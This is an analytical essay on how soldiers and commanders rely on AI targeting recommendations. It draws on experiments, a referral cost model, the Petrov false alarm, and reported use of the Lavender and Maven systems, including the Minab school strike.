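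Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only if they know which recommendations are wrong, as Kahn and colleagues did at West Point. The Israeli result counts against the claim that soldiers give a machine's advice more weight than a colleague's, but it does not show how often they would approve a machine's mistakes, especially after hours of work. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The commenter contrasted their caution with reports that operators in Gaza had approved recommendations in as little as 20 seconds.

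The larger gap at high collateral damage may reflect fear of responsibility, but it may also reflect the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who considers AI intelligence less reliable has good reason to demand better evidence as the expected harm grows, even if nobody would blame him. Fear of responsibility could also make a machine's advice more attractive. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which a person feels less guilt because a machine contributed to the decision. To test for fear of blame, researchers could keep the target and the evidence the same and vary whether the participant or a superior is accountable for the strike.

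This result is also hard to attribute to military culture. Another reader reports in a comment on Schneier's post that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. These differences are in approval generally, not in distrust of AI, and most of the traits behind them predate military service. Shereshevsky points to earlier research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high, so civilians might have shown the same gap.

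The preference for human officers might still be partly cultural. Participants may have trusted intelligence officers as fellow members of an organisation whose training and standards they knew, rather than distrusted algorithms in general. Their military's AI targeting systems had also received much critical press coverage. It would help to repeat the experiment in an army whose soldiers think poorly of their intelligence branch. If the gap disappeared there, that would suggest the Israeli result had more to do with the standing of the human officers than with a general dislike of machines.

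### What explanations change

Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* describes a "black box" as a model whose inputs and workings are opaque to its users. If soldiers refuse a recommendation because they cannot see what it is based on, showing them should reduce refusals. In the second experiment of *Black Box Warfare*, the strike scenarios included three pieces of source data, according to the same comment on Schneier's post. The paper's abstract reports that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information "eliminated" the gap between the human and AI sources.

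The two descriptions may refer to the same result, since a gap can shrink until it is no longer statistically significant without falling to zero. If everyone in the second experiment saw the source data, as the comment suggests, the estimated effect of explanations also depends on comparing two separate groups of participants, who may have differed in other ways, such as when they took part. Randomly assigning people within one experiment to see or not see the data would avoid this problem.

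A smaller gap may not mean better decisions. Explanations are useful if they help soldiers accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, but if they only make every recommendation more convincing, soldiers will approve more of the mistakes too. All the evidence in front of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado supported the wrong identification, so seeing it listed would probably have made the crew more confident. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's post, raised the related problem that an analyst who sees some of the inputs cannot tell what the system has left out.

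An explanation is more useful if it gives the soldier something to check independently. "This vehicle matches one seen at a weapons store on Tuesday" lets an officer ask for Tuesday's footage, whereas a confidence score of 92 per cent gives him nothing to look up. A good test would include some recommendations with a visible flaw in their source data, such as an out-of-date address, and count how many of those flawed recommendations participants rejected.

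### A robotic adviser and a question without a correct answer

Future officers do not always disregard machines. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a study of 62 cadets at the US Air Force Academy who worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The researchers randomly assigned 41 to a robot with a humanlike face and 21 to a human. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

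The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice about how many soldiers and how many civilians should die. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The more civilians an option sacrificed, the fewer people died in total. Cadets chose first without advice, again after a written recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths, and a third time after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

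| | Robotic adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first recommendation | 20 of 41 (48.8%) | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Of those, changed again after the second | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

The advice seems to have influenced the cadets, since their answers moved towards each recommendation in turn. All 34 cadets who changed their answer after the second recommendation moved towards fewer civilian deaths. But no comparison group answered three times without advice, so some of the movement may have come from being asked again. The close match between the robot and the human is also imprecise. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points, so either adviser could have been considerably more persuasive.

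The researchers write that 14 of the 30 cadets who changed their minds at first made a lasting change, because their final answers differed from their original ones. But only one of the 62 cadets finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, and 19 finished less willing. At least 13 of the 14 had therefore moved past their original position in the direction of the second recommendation, so almost none of the first recommendation's influence remained after the second.

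The tasks differed too much for these results to contradict the Australian ones. The Australian trainees could look at the object and had often seen incorrect labels. The American cadets had no picture to check, had worked with their adviser for months, and faced a question of values with no factually wrong answer. A cadet who changed an answer may just have been persuaded by a consideration the adviser raised. Such a change is neither automation bias nor calibrated reliance, because both depend on how accurate the advice is.

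The cadets' explanations support that reading to some extent. No more than 8 per cent of the explanations at any point amounted to simply following the adviser. The share of cadets who mentioned saving the most lives fell from 49 per cent after the first recommendation to 22 per cent after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 33 to 57 per cent. However, people do not always know what changed their minds, and cadets may be reluctant to admit obeying a robot.

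Several cadets objected to taking moral advice from the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another considered it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice, much as American special operations leaders are more willing to use AI for paperwork than for targeting. Cadets did not question whether the human adviser could reason about morality, although one dismissed him as an idiot. Whether the adviser was a machine thus had a clearer effect on how cadets justified their answers than on the answers themselves.

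The most recognisably military argument was that soldiers had "signed up" for the risk and civilians had not. The share of cadets who mentioned a soldier's duty rose from 14 to 29 per cent after the second recommendation, but the increase was not statistically significant. Civilians can make the same argument, but the study included none for comparison. Most cadets first chose a compromise, as did most people in the earlier study by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), from which the researchers adapted the dilemma.

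*Robots in the moral loop* interprets the return towards protecting civilians as cadets reasserting their own moral preferences. If so, their military education may have helped them resist the first recommendation. But every cadet received the advice to protect civilians last, so they may only have been following the most recent advice. Giving half the cadets the two recommendations in the opposite order would show which explanation is right.

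## Rank, blame and passing the decision up

A soldier who doubts a recommendation but cannot disprove it can refer it to a superior, who has more authority and perhaps more information. Rules of engagement may also require even a confident junior officer to refer certain targets, or strikes that would probably kill many civilians, to a senior commander. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, Michael Gordon of the New York Times reported that the commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them.

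Limits of this kind usually cover attacks, since a soldier seldom needs permission to hold fire. Where no limit applies, he decides for himself whether to ask a superior, and that depends partly on how his unit treats people who ask. He may not know what he will have to answer for. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, Australia's main doctrine on lawful targeting does not settle what standard a soldier must meet when a recommendation comes from AI.

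### When referral is worth the delay

A simple model shows when it makes sense for a soldier to pass a decision up. Suppose a recommendation to strike a vehicle has probability p of being right. Accepting wrong advice causes harm A, rejecting right advice causes harm R, and referring the decision to a superior causes harm D, mostly through delay and the use of the superior's time. The expected harm is (1 − p)A for accepting, pR for rejecting and D for referring, and the soldier should choose the option with the lowest expected harm.

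Suppose that hitting the wrong vehicle costs 100, letting the right one escape costs 20 and referring costs 5.

| Probability that the advice is right | Accept | Reject | Refer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 4 | 5 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 5 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 10 | 18 | 5 | Refer |
| 0.97 | 3 | 19.4 | 5 | Accept |

Rejecting has a lower expected loss than referring when 20p is less than 5, so he should reject when p is below 0.25. Accepting has a lower expected loss when 100(1 − p) is less than 5, so he should accept when p is above 0.95. Between those two points he should refer. This includes advice that is right nine times in ten, because the loss from a wrong strike is 20 times the loss from referring.

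If D rises to 15, perhaps because the superior is busy, the band for referral shrinks to between 0.75 and 0.85. It disappears once D exceeds AR/(A + R), or about 16.7. D may be above that level for a crew with a minute to decide and no direct link to headquarters, like the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

The model may also explain why commanders tie compulsory referral to civilian harm. If A rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the soldier should accept without asking only when p is above 0.995. Hardly anyone can tell a 99 per cent chance from a 99.5 per cent one during an operation, so a fixed rule is probably safer than the soldier's judgement.

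### How blame changes the sums

Soldiers act on the downsides they perceive, including those for their own careers. Small changes in those perceptions can greatly shift the thresholds at which they accept a recommendation, reject it or pass the decision up.

| What the soldier perceives | A | R | D | Refers when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The costs above | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.95 |
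| Heavy blame for a wrong strike, none for asking | 200 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 and 0.99 |
| Asking looks weak | 100 | 20 | 17 | Never |
| The computer shares the blame for a wrong strike | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.90 |
| Nobody minds a missed target | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 and 0.95 |

A soldier who fears blame for a bad strike but none for asking will refer almost every decision to a superior. A soldier whose crew sees asking for help as a sign of nerves will never refer one, even though the real penalty for asking is still 5. Both can judge the software correctly, so culture can change what soldiers do with a recommendation even when it doesn't affect how accurate they think it is.

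The last row reflects psychological research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were equally bad. If armies judge their members in the same way, a soldier risks less blame for wrongly rejecting a strike than for wrongly approving one. That may partly explain why the Israeli personnel described in the abstract Schneier quotes were cautious about AI-recommended strikes.

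Air defence officers can also be blamed for not firing. The USS Stark did not fire at the Iraqi jet that attacked her in 1987, and the US Navy removed her captain, Glenn Brindel, from command and reprimanded him. The following year, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Her captain, Will Rogers, stayed in command and later received the Legion of Merit for his service in that post. An officer who compared the two outcomes could reasonably conclude that holding fire was the greater risk to a career. However, the Navy had other complaints about the Stark's readiness, and the comparison does not show that Rogers was thinking of his career when he fired.

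The fourth row is an example of moral buffering. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the idea to military software in 2006. She warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems could weaken users' sense of responsibility and so erode accountability.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 274 people recruited online. Each watched ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble and had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

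Participants with only one action left felt less responsible than everyone else, but having two, four or six made no detectable difference. They could reject every action, but did so in less than 2 per cent of decisions overall and about 3 per cent when they had a single option. It is less clear whether those who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible instead. According to the paper's abstract, participants judged the AI's responsibility much the same in every group, but the results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

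The participants were civilians and nobody could get hurt. Those with one option may have been right to feel less responsible, since they had little power to prevent the crash. But the finding matters for any targeting screen that offers only one strike and a button to approve it, because an officer who presses it has formally made the decision but may not feel that he has.

A superior can also be a buffer. The junior officer may feel that the real decision is made higher up, while the superior assumes that someone below has examined the evidence, so both can sign in good faith when neither has checked it.

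### Eighty referrals a day

Referral takes up the attention of people who have little to spare. If a unit refers 80 recommendations a day and each takes ten minutes to examine, its commander needs more than 13 hours a day for this alone. If he can spare only three hours, he has two and a quarter minutes for each.

The commander could leave some referrals unanswered, which raises D for everyone who is waiting. If soldiers were free to choose whether to refer decisions, they would then refer fewer, and the queue would shorten. Where referral is compulsory, they can't do this, so the commander has to work faster, and the ten-minute check becomes a two-minute one while the paperwork looks the same.

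More detail on the commander's screen may not help. Balis and O'Neill write that a brigade headquarters doesn't need detailed information about individual soldiers and couldn't cope with it, and should work from a general picture of its units. A commander who has to judge 80 individual vehicles is working at the wrong level. He could delegate the easier cases to a deputy or raise the threshold for referral, but both mean trusting somebody junior with decisions the rule was meant to take away from them.

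### When the second check adds little

Two checks can be much safer than one if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a junior officer and his superior each catch 70 per cent of wrong recommendations. Of 100 wrong recommendations, the junior officer catches 70 and misses the other 30. The superior then catches 21 of those 30, so 9 get through.

Their mistakes are probably related. The 30 that the junior passed are presumably the most convincing ones, and the superior may see them on the same display, fed by the same sensors. He also knows that a competent officer has already approved them. Balis and O'Neill note that people presented with expert opinion, from a machine or a person, are more inclined to consent than to doubt. If the superior catches only 20 per cent of what the junior passed, 24 of the 100 get through, compared with 30 without a superior.

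The second check can even do harm. If the junior relaxes because somebody senior will look again, and now catches only half of the errors, 40 get through, which is more than one careful officer working alone would let through.

This changes the referral rule too, because D is the full cost of referral only if the superior always decides correctly. Otherwise, the cost of the errors he lets through has to be added to D. If the original costs still apply and the superior never blocks good advice but catches 70 per cent of the errors sent to him, referral is the best choice only when p is between 0.70 and about 0.93. If he catches only 20 per cent, referral is never the best choice, and the soldier should decide alone.

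Approval rates cannot show which kind of superior a unit has. Rumsfeld's office approved all of the more than 50 strikes submitted to it. This could mean that nobody there examined them closely. It could equally mean that planners dropped or redesigned weak proposals first because they knew who would read the file, in which case the rule improved decisions without anyone in Washington refusing a strike.

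### Mission command and centralised command

Mission command is a style in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. According to Balis and O'Neill, whose paper is mainly about British defence, Western forces tend to adopt it to varying degrees and reinforce it through training and exercises. Officers trained this way should feel entitled to accept or reject a recommendation themselves, and should pass it up when it goes beyond their commander's intent.

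AI makes this harder to sustain. Balis and O'Neill point out that it gives junior commanders information that only their seniors used to have, which favours delegation, but also lets a distant headquarters watch the front. They expect senior commanders to be increasingly tempted to "take control". A lieutenant who knows that a general is watching the same video may start to refer decisions upward that the doctrine still leaves to him.

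Western practice was never uniform. The American forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 endorsed mission command but referred some air strikes to a cabinet member for approval. The same army can handle decisions about ground manoeuvre and air targeting quite differently.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is more centralised. A commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a Communist Party committee takes the unit's major decisions. In an emergency the commander may act first, but must report to the committee afterwards. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, examined the PLA's criticisms of itself in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). One of them, the "five incapables", is that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

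An officer with those weaknesses has good reason to ask before acting. But Chinese military newspapers use the phrase to call for better training, and it does not measure how often officers refer decisions to their superiors or what they do with algorithmic advice. It is also evidence that the PLA's leaders want commanders to show more initiative.

Centralisation could make a junior officer more likely to pass an AI recommendation up or more likely to accept it. He will probably pass it up if it counts as one more uncertain report. If it comes from a system that headquarters chose and runs, he may treat it almost as an order and accept it. Which he does may depend on whether his regulations treat the computer as a source of evidence or as an authority.

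### Stanislav Petrov

Soviet regulations in 1983 came close to treating early-warning computers as an authority. In the early hours of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow when the computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The system rated the alert's reliability "highest". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the protocol based the decision on the computer's readings. Separate operators told him they could see no missiles, but they were only a support service.

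He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was suspicious partly because the alert was so clear. It had apparently passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that was possible. He put the odds that he was right at even, and waited 23 minutes to learn that nothing had been launched. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles, and the program that should have filtered out the error had failed.

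Petrov's superiors had both the computer's alarm and his opinion that it was wrong. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, explains on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says Petrov relayed the warning to higher levels as a false alarm. In popular versions of the story, however, he keeps the alarm from his superiors. The BBC's article says he decided not to report the launches, although it also describes the telephone call.

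Petrov rejected the computer's conclusion when he referred the matter to his superiors. He said that if he had simply confirmed the strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". In that organisation, passing the warning on without objection would have meant accepting the computer's conclusion, and his superiors would have had nothing else to go on. A referral is much more useful when the subordinate adds what he knows and how sure he is.

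Petrov believed that nobody could have corrected him if he was wrong, but Podvig disagrees. At least three more command centres were above his, ending with the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if none had, he argues, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate, and would not have launched until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

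If Podvig is right, that last requirement was a stronger safeguard than the three command centres. Officers at each level might have deferred to the same alarm for the same reasons, but an explosion would have been evidence from a different source. Podvig still thinks Petrov's decision was brave and correct, partly because the satellites' designers took pride in having computers make the assessment instead of people. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

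Petrov's own explanation was cultural. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought any of them would have raised the alarm. This is plausible, but none of them faced the same screen that night, and he was describing his own good judgement 30 years later.

RFE/RL reports that his superiors afterwards praised him and promised a reward, but then reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post. By his account, the faults in the system had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. A colleague who heard about this could have concluded that contradicting the computer was dangerous even when it was wrong.

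### Authority on the flight deck

Some organisations try to remove that danger. A high-reliability organisation is one that runs hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. According to high-reliability theory, authority in such an organisation moves during an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

The best-known evidence comes from American aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise through training and deployment under four captains. They found that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw a danger, without asking anyone, although they had expected a steep hierarchy with constant formal orders. Superiors might review the decision later, but they did not penalise him if he was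 wrong and often congratulated him in public if he was right.

In terms of the model, the Navy had removed the personal penalty for rejecting. It could do this because a pilot who is told not to land can usually go round again, which is much safer than landing on a fouled deck, where the pilot may die. The sailor could also only stop a landing, not order one. A missile crew cannot copy this directly, because holding fire may endanger everyone aboard if the missile on the screen is real.

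The carriers' system of checks is easier to transfer. Before each landing, sailors set the four arresting-cable engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. They repeated the settings in two places, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening on the communications net. Experienced listeners paid attention to any departure from the routine. The Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing in April 1987, after about a million individual settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting leading to the loss of an aircraft.

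This figure counts lost aircraft, so it does not show how many settings were wrong or which listener caught them. The study also had no comparison group of less reliable ships, and Rochlin and colleagues called their conclusions preliminary. They published in a naval journal and were writing about a navy that had hosted them. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, adds that the units originally studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations around them.

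A practice can evidently be well established in one part of a service and missing elsewhere on the same ship or on a ship nearby. On the carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, the navigation bridge worked under more formal and traditional rules than the flight deck, and Roberts thought it would benefit from the flight deck's approach. The Enterprise ran aground off San Diego around the time of the research. In 2024 the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg, which was escorting a carrier, lacked the habit of speaking up that researchers had admired on flight decks.

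Another obstacle is structural, as Ding explains in *Machine Failing*. According to normal accidents theory, the main rival to the high-reliability school, systems in which small faults spread quickly need central control, while systems whose parts interact in complicated ways need decisions by people on the spot who understand them. Many weapons have both properties, so any fixed division of authority will sometimes put the decision at the wrong level. High-reliability theorists answer that authority can shift with the situation, as it did on the flight deck.

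It may be hard to tell who has the relevant expertise to judge algorithmic advice. A colonel knows more than a corporal about the aims of the campaign but may know less about whether a data link has failed, and a contractor's engineer may know more about that than either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists ways an air traffic controller could respond to doubtful advice. The controller could accept, override or modify it, ask pilots, supervisors or ground staff to verify it, call technical support, or switch off part of the system. Only some of these options involve asking someone of higher rank. The list is a proposal and has not been tested experimentally.

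### An experiment with a third option

The experiments by Kahn and colleagues at West Point and by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia are of little help here, because participants had to choose between two answers and could not refer the decision to anyone. Some of the cadets who kept their first answer may have wanted to ask someone else. Experiments that let soldiers refer a decision seem to be rare.

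Researchers could base such an experiment on the referral model. They could tell participants how reliable each recommendation is, fix the penalties for each kind of error, and add a button that sends the decision to a superior but deducts a known number of points. They would then record the reliability at which each person switches from rejecting to referring, and the higher reliability at which that person starts accepting.

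Those two points would show which perceived cost had changed. With the original costs, they should be 0.25 and 0.95. In a unit where people are ashamed to ask, so that D feels like 10, they would move to 0.50 and 0.90. In a unit where people place half the blame for a wrong strike on the computer, only the upper point would move, also to 0.90. Both units would accept advice at the same point, so an experiment that recorded only acceptance would not distinguish them.

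Such an experiment would also need superiors who sometimes make mistakes. If the superior is always right, participants will learn to pass decisions up whenever they are unsure. In a better design, the superior would catch 70 per cent of errors in some sessions and 20 per cent in others, and researchers would test whether participants notice the difference and go back to deciding for themselves.

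## Wartime orders and tempo: Gaza and Iran

Superiors rule on the recommendations that subordinates send them, and also decide how many recommendations arrive, how long anyone may spend on each one and how much harm a strike may cause. In wartime, such orders can make acceptance the normal response even if every operator judges the software correctly. Israel's war in Gaza and the US war with Iran offer evidence of this, though much of it comes from unnamed officers and officials.

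### How orders produce acceptance

Suppose software scores every man in a district by how closely he resembles a known fighter. The commander sets the threshold above which a name goes to the targeting officers, and one day he lowers it to get more targets.

| | High threshold | Lower threshold | Names added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Fighters | 950 | 2,400 | 1,450 |
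| Not fighters | 50 | 600 | 550 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 20% | 27.5% |

The officers still see the same screen and the same kind of label. If they catch half of the mistakes in both cases, they wrongly approve 25 people under the high threshold and 300 under the lower one, twelve times as many.

Limits on civilian harm also change what a careful officer should do. In the referral model, the expected loss was 10 from accepting advice that was right nine times in ten and 18 from rejecting it. Those figures left out bystanders, who may die even when the target is genuine. If bombing a family home adds 30 to the expected loss from accepting, the total is 40 and the officer should reject the advice. But if his orders permit that number of civilian deaths, he may leave out the 30, and accepting is again the better choice by his superiors' standard.

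Time limits and quotas reduce checking more directly. An officer who needs ten minutes to find an error but has only one must decide on the software's label alone. If he must also give his commander 50 targets by evening, he has to replace each one he rejects. A commander who praises whoever finishes first also makes careful officers look slow. An officer under these pressures may know exactly how often the software is wrong and still approve its recommendations, which is not automation bias.

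### What the Lavender sources described

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the Gaza war. Abraham wrote it for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. According to Fortune, the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. The system was supposed to mark members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. An earlier +972 report (summarised by The Conversation) described another system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), that proposes buildings to bomb.

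Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. Abraham reports that officers did not have to examine why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

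A sample of 300 names would give the average accuracy to within about three percentage points, but only for the threshold in force at the time, which the army could have changed afterwards. If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target was male would remove only the women among them.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working eight hours a day could complete in under six weeks. Ten minutes might still be too little to establish what a man does for Hamas, but the comparison suggests that the reviews were short as much because commanders wanted the names quickly as because there were so many.

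In the Guardian's version of the testimony, which Ednews reprinted, the officer said he did dozens of these reviews a day and added nothing as a human beyond "a stamp of approval". People with automation bias do not usually notice it, but this officer knew that the system made mistakes and that he was not catching them. This suggests that he was following a procedure rather than trusting the system.

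Abraham's sources also said that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in order to kill one junior operative. IMEMC, a Palestinian news outlet, lists other elements of the account, including unguided bombs dropped on homes and software that miscounted the people inside. Sometimes the army bombed a home when the target was not there, because officers had not checked in real time.

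### The army's denial

The Israeli military's statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the military as saying that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts".

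In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) thinks the two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Both sides agree that the software gathers data about people and that a human approves the strike. In his view, the army describes how it designed the tools and how its procedures are supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war.

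| Claim by the sources | Mainly about | State of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a name | Operators, at a pace others set | The army had not explicitly denied it when Elliott wrote |
| Officers had no duty to examine the raw intelligence | Orders | The army says analysts check targets independently |
| Intelligence staff widened the search criteria, producing 37,000 names | Orders | The army says these are not confirmed targets |
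| Officers could kill 15 or 20 civilians to reach a junior operative | Orders | The army rejects the idea of a policy of mass killing and says it follows the law |
| Officers bombed homes without checking that the target was there | Operators, orders or both | Outsiders cannot check individual strikes |

Most of the serious claims are therefore about orders. Even the claim about the 20-second review is only partly about operators, since a junior officer cannot give himself more time by deciding to be careful.

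Elliott looks for support in the military's public figures. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time to review them, and he considers diligent review at that pace implausible. But ten lawyers sharing the work would have nearly 17 minutes for each target, 50 times as long as 20 seconds. His figures suggest haste at the legal stage, but they do not confirm what Abraham's source said about intelligence officers.

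Elliott's article also drew a long reply from Cox, a former US military lawyer who says he reviewed thousands of target files. Cox argues that lawyers do not have to see every file in a large war, and that reporting based on unnamed sources needs much more caution than Elliott showed. The caution is fair. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the Royal United Services Institute, concludes that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

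The software itself may also have been poor. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who followed such a tool only as often as his superiors thought it deserved would still be relying on it too much.

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior Israeli officers had disagreed about the quality of the intelligence AI produced, whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny, and whether the emphasis on AI had weakened the intelligence branch. If so, the military had no single attitude to the software. Junior officers could keep approving names under a standing order while their superiors argued about whether those names were reliable.

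### Why aversion and rubber-stamping can both be true

In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on intelligence from a machine than from an officer. This does not necessarily contradict Abraham's account, because participants gave their own judgement of a simulated target, while the officers in Gaza said they worked under an order that already set how far to trust the list.

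The experiments also compared recommendations from a person and a machine, whereas an officer working through Lavender's names had no human-made list of the same length to prefer. Suppose that, when free to decide, he approves 70 of 100 targets from a colleague and 60 of 100 from a machine. Under orders to refuse only women, he might approve 97 of 100 from either. He still prefers his colleague's work, but this no longer affects how many targets he approves.

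Neither body of evidence is representative of the whole army. Officers who talk to a critical journalist are probably more troubled by what they did than those who keep quiet, and six accounts are too few to show how common the 20-second review was. If the sources are right about the order two weeks into the war, officers stopped checking because of a specific decision, since temperament and the effects of years of training do not change that quickly. But the shock of the Hamas attack could have changed attitudes just as fast, and commanders were demanding more targets at the same time.

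An experiment could separate the effects of orders and tempo. Researchers could give half of the participants a commander's message telling them to adopt the system's list and saying that a sample of its targets was 90 per cent accurate. Independently, they could limit half of each group to 20 seconds per target. If the gap between human and machine sources disappeared after the message, that would support the explanation based on orders. If it disappeared only under the time limit, that would suggest pace matters more than the command.

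### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to prepare these targets. Air Force Times explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. It works alongside Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

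An article in War on the Rocks divides the day by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. A hundred people handling ten targets each could have spent over two hours on every one, and staff had chosen many of the targets before the day began. The figure is therefore not comparable to the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on a target.

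A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), offers better evidence of haste. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and check them against an operation's aims, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to settle the targets.

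### The Minab school

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, nevertheless described the site as an active cruise-missile base, Reuters reported (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026).

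Early accounts of the Minab school strike pointed to old intelligence, not software. In March, officials told The New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

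In September, the Bloomberg investigation added an account of Maven's role. Its sources said that the database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that the site was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and that Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

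On this account, people had wrongly labelled the school as a barracks years earlier, and the error did not come from Maven misreading an image. Maven included the site among its recommendations, so busy staff saw an old mistake as a newly recommended target. Somebody preparing the list by hand from the same database could have made the same error, but more slowly and with more chances for a colleague to question it.

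The officials also said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said users often come to understand such a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

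If the officials are right, this was an error of omission. The belief at Centcom may well be one of Schein's unspoken assumptions, and it resembles the belief aboard the Gettysburg that the identification equipment was working. But poor training or a confusing display could also have produced it. The reporting does not say how many people at Centcom held the belief, or whether any of them handled the Minab entry.

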